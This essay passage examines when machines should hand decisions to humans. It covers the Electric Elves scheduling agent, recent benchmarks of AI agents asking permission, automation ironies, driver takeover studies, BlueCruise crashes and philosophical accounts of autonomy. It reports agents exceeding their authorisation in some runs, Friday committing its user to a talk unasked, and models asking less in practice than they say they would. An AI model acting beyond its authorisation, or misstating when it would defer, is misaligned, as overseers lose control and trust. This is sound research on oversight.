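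Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes by itself. It also ran auctions to choose speakers for the group's research meetings and settled five of the seven without human help. It never repeated its earlier serious mistakes. Most of the remaining errors were small, such as asking the user a few minutes sooner than necessary.

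This is encouraging, but the users included the developers, no comparison group worked without the system, and Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't easily tell whether a decision was the best one available. Some users also adapted to Friday by arriving a minute or two early in case it decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

In simulations with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy involved more than one transfer in 70% of cases. Handing the decision back once was usually enough when waiting did almost no harm.

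All these calculations treat each decision separately. Scerri and colleagues point out that if a machine passes many decisions to the same person, she becomes less likely to answer any of them promptly. That matters for the hospital, where one consultant might receive forty doubtful letters in a morning.

### What happens as the human's skill falls

Now suppose the human's decision is worth only 7 points and everything else in the example stays the same. The best limit falls from 10 minutes to 2.5, and the value falls to about 6.12. The shorter limit reduces the share of cases in which the human answers in time, and so makes the decision, from 63% to 22%.

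Asking now gains only 0.12 points over acting at once. The simple formula ignores the effect of interrupting the human. If an interruption loses even 0.2 points, the machine should stop asking altogether. The same happens if the human stays at 10 and the machine improves from 6 to 9, since only the difference affects the limit.

Under a rule that maximises the quality of decisions, a machine waits less time for people as their skill falls. This may give them less practice, which could reduce their skill further and shorten the wait again. How much skill people lose this way is an empirical question, but the rule wouldn't account for the loss in any case, because it evaluates each decision separately and takes the human's skill as given.

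One could add a bonus to the formula for each decision a human makes, either because making decisions keeps people in practice or because deciding for oneself has value even when the result is no better. In the example, a bonus of 3 points would restore the ten-minute limit. Someone would have to justify the size of the bonus, but it fits within the formula.

The formula accounts less well for authority. It treats the human and the machine as two sources of decisions that differ in quality and speed. If the machine's decisions are at least as good as the human's, it never hands a decision back, even one that is hers to make. When Friday volunteered Tambe for the talk, it wrongly predicted that he would be willing. Even if the prediction had been right, he might have wanted to be asked.

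The formula also leaves out consent. The machine gains control at time T whether the user has agreed, ignored the question or never seen it. The formula doesn't specify who is answerable for what the machine then does, either. That might be whoever set the limit, provided they meet the tracing condition.

Electric Elves dealt with part of this by letting users set constraints. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and some required it to ask them in certain situations. Friday could not break a constraint even when doing so had a higher expected value. When Scerri and colleagues combined ten constraints from all the users, the constraints ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 possible situations. Giving constraints this priority is probably the right way to handle authority, since a limit does little if the machine can override it whenever it predicts a slightly better outcome. But the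 constraints protected only the user who set them, and Friday still accounted for the colleagues in the meeting room only by subtracting from an option's expected value.

### When AI agents should ask for information

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using transfer-of-control strategies to govern when today's AI agents act, request information, seek authorisation or return control. It adds that the models would have to allow for tools that behave unexpectedly and for irreversible actions.

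Most recent work addresses the narrower problem of whether a question is worth the user's attention. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a rule from decision theory. The agent estimates how much better its best action would be with an answer than without one, and asks only if the improvement exceeds a penalty for asking. Suppose an agent has to book one of two flights, and the right one is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. If it has no idea which one the user prefers, booking now is worth 5 points on average, so it should ask unless the penalty is more than 5. If it is 95% sure, asking is worth at most half a point.

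An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level ignores what is at stake. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14, while the best fixed confidence level scored 11.49. Across four kinds of task, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

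The method did less well in a later comparison. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. It measured the burden on the user by counting each question and adding a penalty if the question was hard to read or unnecessary. Agents with an adapted version of the rule scored slightly lower on the tasks than agents that could ask freely (47.4 against 49.4 out of 100) and burdened the user slightly more. The adaptation may partly explain this, but the result suggests that a model's estimate of a question's value can be unreliable.

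Zhang and colleagues reduced the burden more with a much cruder rule, which limited agents to between one and three questions per task. The burden fell by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the score they had earned with unlimited questions. Confirmations that company policy required did not count toward the limit. This exemption is important because an agent that has used up its questions should still have to ask before spending the user's money.

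### When AI agents should ask for permission

An agent may know every relevant fact and still need permission to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move a thumbnail to the bin, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, but it would need permission to delete the thumbnail permanently, even though it has the same instruction and information in both cases.

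A common rule of thumb partly covers such cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent go to a human if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what it may spend by itself. Any one of these conditions is enough, so the agent has to ask before permanently deleting a file, however confident it is. But the rule would allow a reversible action that nobody had asked for, such as moving a meeting when the user only wanted to know about scheduling conflicts.

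*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) sets a standard that catches more of these. A user who says "cancel my reservation" assumes that she has only one. The agent may cancel if its search confirms this, or if it has asked and she has named the reservation or approved the cancellation as it stands. It may also cancel first if it tells her about the second reservation while the cancellation can still be undone. If it cancels in any other case, it has overreached. The paper compares this to American agency law, under which an agent who should realise that an instruction is ambiguous ordinarily has no authority to act on it. Cancelling first is easier for the user but relies on her reading the message in time, so it has the same weakness as Friday's time limit.

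Pochampally tested whether ten current models ask when they should. The models were given 156 short scenarios and chose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. They then carried out 48 of the scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out the task than when it only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question.

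The scenarios were artificial, and the two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop isn't known. The drop is still a good reason not to trust an agent's answers about when it would ask. Three of the models followed explicit written rules with at least 97% accuracy, so an organisation that wants to hear about certain decisions has good reason to list them.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduces *AuthorizationBench*, a test of how often agents exceed their authorisation. The simulated user is a busy professional who doesn't monitor the agent and replies only when it writes to her. According to Pochampally, the test has 286 tasks built from 44 real cases, and agents exceeded their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Agents that asked first exceeded it less often.

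When people use Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code for complex tasks, it pauses to ask questions more often than they interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This doesn't show that it asks about the right things, but people who rarely interrupt an agent depend heavily on it to hand decisions back.

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study how an agent might learn when to hand a decision back. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. They prove that under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting more independently, the human can't lose by it. The main conditions are that asking is burdensome and that the two sides' incentives are linked in a particular way. The result depends heavily on this link, which they treat as something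 for designers to build in, not something to expect. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the overseer learned to step in there, and together they avoided it completely. But in this model the human can change an action only if the agent has asked, so human control depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

### When nobody answers

Recent designs for AI agents differ on what should happen when a request for approval gets no reply. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the agent stops and resumes only when the approver responds, much as the first version of Friday did. This protects the approver's authority, but if she is on holiday, the work may not get done. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets a deadline, after which the agent follows a safe default that the organisation's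 policy defines in advance.

Under a safe default, unlike Friday's five-minute limit, the machine may not act on its own judgment when the human doesn't respond. The value of the default replaces Q_A in the formula. It will often be lower, and when it is, the machine should wait longer for the human.

If an agent asks to delete a file and nobody responds, the safe default is to leave the file alone. The choice is harder for a hospital system that sorts letters. A doubtful letter left unsorted could be about a patient with a failing heart valve, but if the system marks every such letter urgent when staff don't respond, urgent patients will wait longer. Somebody at the hospital has to choose the default beforehand and take responsibility for it, because on a busy afternoon it may determine where most of the letters handed back to staff go.

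## Can people take control back when they are asked to?

A person who responds when a machine hands over a decision may still be unable to take control of it. Suppose the hospital's system passes a doubtful letter to the consultant and she opens it at once. To judge the case, she has to give it her full attention, find out what has happened to the patient so far, and have enough time and skill. If the system has already suggested a category, she must also be willing to overrule it. The handback restores control only if she meets all these conditions, and working alongside a reliable machine can make most of them harder to meet.

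### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem, based on industrial plants and, to a lesser extent, aircraft. Designers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable. They leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, along with watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest situations with less practice.

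An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has mostly watched the plant run for a long time may perform like a novice. He has to wait to see the effect of each action, and if a reading looks odd, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged the controls. He also needs more skill than usual, because people usually take over when something has gone wrong.

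The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault is also hard to gain and keep without practice, because people learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The hospital's younger doctors are in the same position as those later generations, because they have never sorted referrals.

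Even a skilled operator needs a picture of the current situation. This picture consists of conclusions about what the process is doing and what it will need next, rather than raw readings, and it takes time to form. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has no such preparation and must act on very little information.

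People can't realistically stay ready to take control by watching a machine continuously. According to the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

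Bainbridge argues that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, judging which of its decisions to accept is "an impossible task" for a person. That seems too strong for many uses of AI. The consultant may make worse decisions than the triage system on average but still catch some of its errors, if the two tend to get different letters wrong. She would probably notice if it marked a patient with chest pain and fainting as routine, but she would struggle to check a risk score that combines two hundred measurements.

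### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and industrial experience, and researchers have since tested parts of the argument on drivers. At Level 2 of the car industry's automation scale, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to step in. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over.

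*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments by Volvo Cars researchers with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes.

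Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers had the wrong expectations. They saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act. The 28% is hard to interpret because it combines cars and bags, and a driver might reasonably decide that a bag isn't worth an emergency stop. We also can't tell from it how many of the same people would have hit the object if they had been driving themselves. But the result suggests that a safeguard can't ensure people will step in if it only checks where they are looking.

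In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when the car was driving than when they drove manually, and they had less time left before a collision. Most of them responded proactively to hazards when they drove manually.

Trust may explain some of the delay. In *Under pressure*, a 2023 simulator study in which the car's screen failed or showed a ransomware message, drivers who did not resume control reported more trust in the automation than those who did, but this is only a correlation. *Do you trust me?* (2023) put people in a car on public roads, with a hidden experimenter in the back seat imitating parts of the automation. After a couple of hours, most of them did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. The study treats this as evidence that they trusted the car,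 but did not measure trust with a questionnaire. They may also have been right not to intervene, since the car was already avoiding the hazard. People who have learned not to interfere when the automation is right may find it hard to recognise the rare occasions when it is wrong.

### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a request to take over, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres in that time.

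Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across conditions, and much of this variation reflects how much time drivers had. In one experiment, drivers who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while in another, drivers with a 60-second countdown took almost 20. Drivers who take longer may be checking the mirrors and sitting up properly first. Fast takeovers can be dangerous, and some of the studies found severe braking or steering when drivers had little time.

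Drivers took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over if they had been holding a device such as a phone, but only 0.29 seconds longer if they had been doing a visual task that left their hands free. They were about one second faster when they had already taken over once before. This suggests that practice helps, though drivers who have just had one emergency in an experiment may also be expecting another. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

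These averages probably make takeovers look easier than they are. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the published averages left out drivers who never responded. Suppose a thousand drivers each have six seconds to take over. If 990 of them respond in 2.5 seconds on average and ten never respond, the reported average is 2.5 seconds even though ten cars crash. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't be used to decide how much time is safe to allow, because crashes depend on the rare, very slow responses.

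Takeover times also matter less if the car never signals the driver to take over. A Level 2 car can't warn its driver about an obstacle it fails to detect, so the driver has to notice both the obstacle and the car's failure to respond.

### Two crashes in hands-free cars

This happened twice in early 2024 with Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

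In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at almost 75 mph at night hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver mostly looked at the screen in the centre of the car, where he had directions to a charging station. He glanced ahead three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds. A camera was monitoring his eyes, but the software classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

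The car had alerted the driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. But a brief glance ahead reset the timer for these alerts, so a driver could look away for most of a journey without triggering one. The driver in this crash later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and he may well have believed it.

The other crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The driver was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, was impaired by alcohol and was probably using her phone. The monitoring system could not detect whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in the same line of sight.

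The NTSB found that both drivers had adequate opportunity to see the hazard and avoid it. Both could therefore have taken over in time. In San Antonio, the driver ahead of the Ford avoided the hazard by changing lanes quickly. The Ford's driver had the time and presumably the skill to do the same, but he was relying on the car and wasn't watching the road.

The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019 recorded that some drivers stopped paying attention or failed to respond to warnings to retake control. Ford says that it improved the displays and messages before it released BlueCruise, and that the technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. But the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that drivers using such systems are much more likely than others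 to focus on phones or screens, according to Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel don't improve*.

Nobody knows how often takeovers fail on real roads. The NTSB concludes that the US regulator's crash database is probably incomplete, so it is a poor guide to which cars are safer. Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, while most other carmakers reported fewer than 32 each. But Tesla learns of most of its crashes from data its cars transmit, whereas Ford learned of one of the two fatal crashes from a post on a message board and of the other from the NTSB.

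Level 3 would make drivers depend even more on a timely request to take over. Some executives and experts think passing control back and forth is unworkable or unsafe, according to Reuters' *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026). Mercedes-Benz, the only carmaker to have introduced Level 3 in the United States, recently halted its programme there because demand was weak for a system that worked only at limited speeds and in certain places. The decision therefore isn't evidence that drivers failed to take over. Ford still plans to offer an eyes-off system from 2028.

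### People who supervise decisions

A consultant who checks referral letters has minutes rather than a driver's seconds, so her main difficulty is more likely to be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine misses. If the system marks a worrying letter "routine", she might read the worrying sentence and assume the system has already taken it into account. Or she might never look for a missing test result because the system hasn't flagged one.

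The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers, and students in a simulated emergency who followed a robot away from the fire exits. These cases show that automation bias can override fairly plain evidence, but not how often a supervisor in an ordinary office lets an error through. The 28% rate in the Volvo experiment is for drivers facing a sudden obstacle, and there is no good reason to expect the same rate among doctors or loan officers.

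Even people who don't trust AI much can have too much of its work to check properly. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. A senior engineer with two hours a day for these reviews could spend 15 minutes on each of eight changes. If AI helped her colleagues produce forty, she would have three minutes for each, and her approval would be a much weaker check. The Straits Times also cites an eight-month study of a US technology company, in which higher productivity with generative AI came with mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decision-making.

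Busy people don't always defer to the computer. Bainbridge cites an older study in which people let the computer assign most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. Stepping in doesn't always improve the result. In another study she cites, the whole system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. Similarly, a hospital saves no time if a consultant reads every letter as carefully as before and then compares her judgement with the system's output, though she may be an excellent safeguard.

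### What training and design can change

Reminders and instructions to be careful seem to do little by themselves, since the Volvo drivers had both. Practice looks more promising. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that isn't possible. Airlines similarly encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, and also train them in how the automation can fail.

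No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge says that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies, not specific responses. Written procedures can't cover such faults either. An organisation that trains people to follow instructions, and then relies on them to deal with whatever the instructions don't cover, hasn't trained them for the job they'll have to do. Operators get the least practice at taking over from machines that rarely fail, so the most successful automation may need the most spending on training. Companies will probably find this hard to accept, because rare failures seem like a good reason to spend less.

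Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea from automation to the usual remedies of training, procedures and design. By "irony" they mean a solution that makes the problem worse. The BlueCruise camera is arguably an example. It was meant to keep drivers attentive, but a driver could avoid its alerts with a glance, and the absence of alerts may have reassured him.

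Better alerts can help with some of this. In the few studies that compared them, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a visual signal alone. The NTSB wants Ford's monitoring to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, which would directly address the weakness in San Antonio. But alerts can't make a driver expect the car to fail, because they only signal that he isn't looking at the road.

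Explanations and a slower pace could matter more for decisions like the consultant's. Bainbridge argues that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, it has to use methods, criteria and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. The triage system might show which sentences in a letter led to its category, and wait for the consultant before showing the next letter's. This would give her something to disagree with, though it wouldn't ensure that she did. Sterz and colleagues found mixed results for a related measure, in which people form their own view before they see the machine's output.

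A very clear display might even leave people less prepared to take over. People remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, so Bainbridge speculates that operators might learn less about a plant from a display that interprets the data for them. The same worry is plausible for AI summaries. A consultant who reads only a summary of each letter may decide faster but know less about the patient when they have to take the case back from the system.

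Some failures are beyond what people can handle, however good their training and displays are. If stopping is simple and inexpensive, Bainbridge thinks the machine should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the machine must respond automatically. If it can't do so reliably and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Relying on a human to take over in such a case only makes the design look safer than it is.

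### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong, that human can still shield others from blame. This puts the human in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", as may happen to the triage manager who signs a list she can't change. Elish wrote in 2019 that the human in a complex automated system may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". Elish adds that this can happen by accident or by intention. It can happen by accident because investigators and the public naturally look first at the person who was closest to the controls.

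The public seems quick to blame that person. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the robotics researcher David Abbink describes simulation studies in which people held the driver of an automated car responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable. Abbink suspects that people don't realise how much automation reduces a driver's ability to step in. The interview opens with the death of Jeremy Banner, whose Tesla hit a lorry in Florida in 2019, ten seconds after he switched on its autopilot.

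*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) applies the tracking and tracing conditions to three crashes: the Tesla that hit a lorry in 2016, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California in 2018. In each case, the manufacturer required the driver to stay alert and intervene when the automation couldn't cope. The Uber car detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision and determined 1.3 seconds before it that emergency braking was necessary. Uber had disabled emergency braking, and the car was not designed to alert the operator when it was needed. The distracted operator reacted less than a second before impact.

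Calvert and colleagues argue that none of the cars was under meaningful human control, even though either the car or its driver always had operational control. The cars failed the tracking condition because they did not brake for obstacles that people had every reason to want them to avoid. Nobody met both parts of the tracing condition. The drivers could see that others might blame them, but they lacked the ability to monitor the car as the job required. The designers knew the system's limits but, judging by the companies' disclaimers, did not fully see themselves as answerable for it.

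The argument about the designers is the weakest part. A disclaimer is a legal precaution, and a company can issue one while knowing that it is partly to blame. Also, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, tracing requires only that somebody be *in a position to* understand their responsibility. The designers surely were, so the condition can be met even if the carmaker refuses to accept blame. On that reading, someone other than the driver may have been answerable for the crashes.

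The argument about the drivers is stronger, but it doesn't excuse every driver who fails to take over. The Philadelphia driver, whom prosecutors have charged with homicide while driving under the influence, is responsible because she chose to drive after drinking. Responsibility for the San Antonio crash is less clear. The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing one. It also criticised Ford's monitoring and the lack of federal guidelines. The driver can deserve some blame and still be given some that belongs to the people who designed a monitor that a glance could satisfy.

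Investigators need good records to divide the blame fairly, and the machine's owner or maker often holds them. In San Antonio, the car's main BlueCruise module failed to record the crash. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on in either crash. A driver who wants to show that the car gave no warning may therefore depend on the company that would share the blame if he is right.

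The same can happen at the hospital without anybody being reckless. Suppose the triage system returns 60 doubtful letters to the consultant at 4.40 pm, and she leaves at 5 pm. At four minutes a letter, reading them all would take four hours, so she has time for only five letters. The system's log correctly records that it passed all 60 to a qualified doctor. If one of the other 55 patients comes to harm that night, the log will make it look as though the decision was hers, although the handover gave her no more control over it than she had before.

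## When does relying on an AI become heteronomy?

The consultant with 55 unread letters has lost control over what happens to those patients, but her judgement is still her own. If she had four hours, she would read the letters and form a view of each. Suppose instead that she has the four hours and the authority to decide, but has stopped forming her own view and believes whatever category the system assigns.

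People rely on calculators, weather forecasts and each other all day without seeming any less in charge of their lives. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes reliance that leaves a person self-governing from reliance that amounts to being governed.

### Kant on being ruled from outside

Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) illustrates heteronomy of the will with truth-telling. Someone who tells the truth to protect her reputation follows a rule of the form "I ought to do this because I want something else". That rule stops applying when a lie would not harm her reputation. A person with an autonomous will refuses to lie even then, because she could not accept lying as a law for everybody.

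Nobody is giving the first truth-teller orders, but Kant argues that when a desire sets the rule, "an alien impulse" gives the will its law, even though the desire is the person's own. So independence from machines doesn't by itself make anyone autonomous. On this view, a man who deletes his budgeting app and then buys whatever catches his eye is now governed by his desires instead of the app. He may have been closer to governing himself when the app held him to a savings plan he had thought about.

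Kant was looking for the basis of morality, and his standard is too strict to sort everyday uses of AI. By that standard, a driver who follows a phone to the beach is no more autonomous than one who follows a paper map, because both act on a wish to be at the beach. Present-day theories of personal autonomy mostly allow ordinary wishes to count as a person's own, but they keep the idea that an impulse can be foreign to the person who has it. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, mention a smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants to stop wanting cigarettes. A recommender system that learns only from clicks will detect the craving but not the wish to be rid of it, so it may keep offering new games to somebody who is trying to give up gaming. Catena, Tummolini and Santucci (2025), in *Human autonomy with AI in the loop*, use Daniel Dennett's view of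 autonomy as self-control, and argue that a recommender can either add to a person's self-control by filtering information or act as a kind of remote control.

Kant's *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) comes closer to the worry about AI. It describes nonage, the inability to use one's own understanding without somebody else's guidance. Kant imagines a man who relies on a book for his understanding, a pastor for his conscience and a doctor for his diet, and who need not think as long as he can pay. His nonage is self-imposed because he lacks courage rather than understanding. His guardians warn him that walking alone is dangerous, though he would learn to walk after a few falls. Eventually he becomes unable to use his own understanding because he has never tried.

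Kant's complaint is about people who lack the courage to use their own understanding, so it doesn't apply to a patient who follows her doctor's advice because she can't interpret her own blood test. Kant also expects people to follow orders in their jobs and pay their taxes, provided they may argue in public that the order or the tax is wrong. By this standard, the loan officer may apply a lending policy she dislikes. But she shouldn't give up having a view of it, because Kant allows people to postpone enlightenment for a time but not to renounce it.

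In *Thinking for Yourself*, Lanzing, Nys and Smits draw on Kant's ethics to argue that people owe it to themselves to respect and develop their own reason, and that letting AI decide whom to vote for or what to look for in a partner disrespects it, even if no harm follows. They accept that sound use of AI might strengthen people's abilities. The charge of disrespect is plausible for voting, but much less so for using AI to write a self-evaluation at work that nobody will read. Kant's duty to develop one's capacities is wide, meaning that it leaves people some choice about how to fulfil it, so handing a task to a machine doesn't always violate it.

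### Deferring without force or trickery

The man who relies on a book, a pastor and a doctor is an early example of willing deference, which Laitinen and Sahlgren call cognitive heteronomy. They list it among several threats to autonomy, which are easiest to tell apart in a single case. Suppose Maria has a job offer in another city.

- *Coercion* takes away her acceptable options and leaves her reasoning alone. Her present employer threatens to ruin her reputation if she goes.
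- *Manipulation* works on her reasoning by hidden means. An assistant detects that she is anxious late at night, and picks that time to show her stories about people who moved and regretted it.
- *Paternalism* means that somebody else decides for her own good. The assistant declines the offer because it predicts that she would be lonely.
- *Cognitive heteronomy* needs no interference. Maria asks the assistant what to do, it gives an honest answer, and she follows it without asking herself whether she wants to live there.

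A rule against threats, hidden influence and uninvited interference would protect Maria from coercion, manipulation and paternalism, but it would not address her own willingness to defer to the assistant, whose makers may have done nothing wrong.

Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that heteronomy often results from manipulation or a lack of self-respect, as when someone has been led to believe that people like her can't make their own decisions. Kant blames laziness and cowardice. If someone defers to an AI because a domineering parent taught her that her judgement was worthless, Kant's diagnosis is harsh and probably wrong, and telling her to be braver won't help much.

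*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are her own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. Agency means that she can act on them and has meaningful options. A voter deceived by a campaign can still vote, but she does so on beliefs that aren't authentically hers. If a biased algorithm denies a patient treatment, she knows what she wants but can't get it. Prunkl argues that policy documents on AI often use "autonomy" for either part, although the two need different protection.

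Maria's deference damages her authenticity rather than her agency, since she is free to take or refuse the job. But Prunkl also considers losing the competence to make decisions a loss of agency, and expects this to happen if people routinely outsource their decisions. If Maria keeps acting on views that aren't hers, she could therefore lose the ability to act on views of her own.

### One decision and a habit

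Laitinen and Sahlgren therefore ask two questions about deference: whether a person defers in a non-autonomous way on a given occasion, and whether the habit of deferring weakens her capacity to run her own life. The answers can differ. If Maria lets the assistant decide about the job in a week when she is exhausted, she fails to govern herself in an important matter but keeps the capacity to do so next month.

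Relying on an AI can also erode self-determination when a person freely chooses to do so each time. Suppose a man lets an assistant answer the difficult letters his brother sends him. He has good reasons each time, since he is busy, the assistant is more tactful than he is, and he approves the text. After five years, he may no longer know what he thinks of his brother.

Experiments can test whether such habits weaken people's abilities, but we also need to ask when a weakened ability matters. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, argues that losing a skill often does no harm. He was bad at tracking his spending and found it extremely boring. When his bank introduced software that sorts his purchases and suggests a budget, he stopped keeping count in his head. He is sure his ability has declined, but he now saves more money. On Danaher's view, a decline is a serious objection only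 if it spreads beyond the task, or if it affects an ability so valuable in itself that life would be much worse without it. It can also matter if the person would need the skill when the software fails.

Keeping count of groceries is a narrow skill, but nearly every decision, including what to hand over, depends on noticing what one cares about. So the man with the brother has more to lose than Danaher did, even if he spends less of his week writing letters than shopping.

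### The effect of giving orders

*A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* (Rini, 2023) argues that telling an AI what to do can undermine self-government, as deferring to it can. The argument starts from the psychologist Jean Piaget's observations of Swiss boys playing marbles. Younger boys, who took the rules as orders from above, understood them poorly and often made up new ones. Boys who had helped to make the rules followed them much better. Piaget concluded that people become autonomous through give-and-take with others who can ask them for reasons.

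If that is right, unquestioned authority is bad for the person who holds it. Someone who never has to explain an order can give orders on a whim, and gets out of practice at asking whether the whim is a good idea. Rini thinks parents of small children face this risk, since they have to give orders at first and should gradually replace them with reasons. Chatbots may pose a greater risk. They talk like someone who has reasons, but companies design them to comply, and unlike children, they don't grow up and start arguing. A person who commands them for years risks heteronomy in Kant's other sense, rule by her own impulses.

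Rini's remedy is for users to treat chatbots, at least some of the time, as if they were autonomous, by asking for their opinions, inviting disagreement and challenging the reasons they give. Rini thinks present chatbots are mindless, so the practice is meant to benefit users.

The worry is plausible but has little evidence to support it. Piaget studied children learning the rules of a game, which is very different from an adult dictating emails. Rini would probably say that a chatbot differs from other obedient tools because it seems like a person taking orders, but offers no test of whether this matters. Rini acknowledges that the remedy also carries a risk, because taking a chatbot's arguments seriously gives its maker a better chance to manipulate the user. Rini compares this to dealing with a salesperson and trusts that questioning will expose bad motives. That may be true when both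 sides argue about equally well, but it is much less reassuring if the chatbot can produce a good argument for anything.

### The choice to delegate

Danaher replies more generally to critics of AI assistants that choosing to delegate can itself be an autonomous act. He takes three conditions for autonomous choice from the philosopher Joseph Raz: a rationale the person can understand, an adequate range of valuable options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. An AI system's recommendation may be opaque, but the user still decides whether to follow it. She can understand her reason for that decision, for example that the system has found her good flights before. An assistant can also make her options more manageable by cutting a thousand films down to ten.

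Danaher takes manipulation more seriously, because commercial companies build most assistants and can keep adjusting what each user sees. But he adds that nobody has ever formed preferences free of outside influence, and that the Church once shaped ordinary Europeans' choices in pervasive and highly restrictive ways. He also argues that no law or moral duty compels anyone to use an assistant. Laitinen and Sahlgren largely agree. They see no threat to a person's autonomy in the delegation itself if she delegates deliberately and without pressure, and gains time for things that matter more to her.

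The sociologist Émile Durkheim went further, in a passage that Rini discusses. He held that people who blindly carry out an order are as free as if they had acted on their own initiative, as long as they understand why they should obey blindly.

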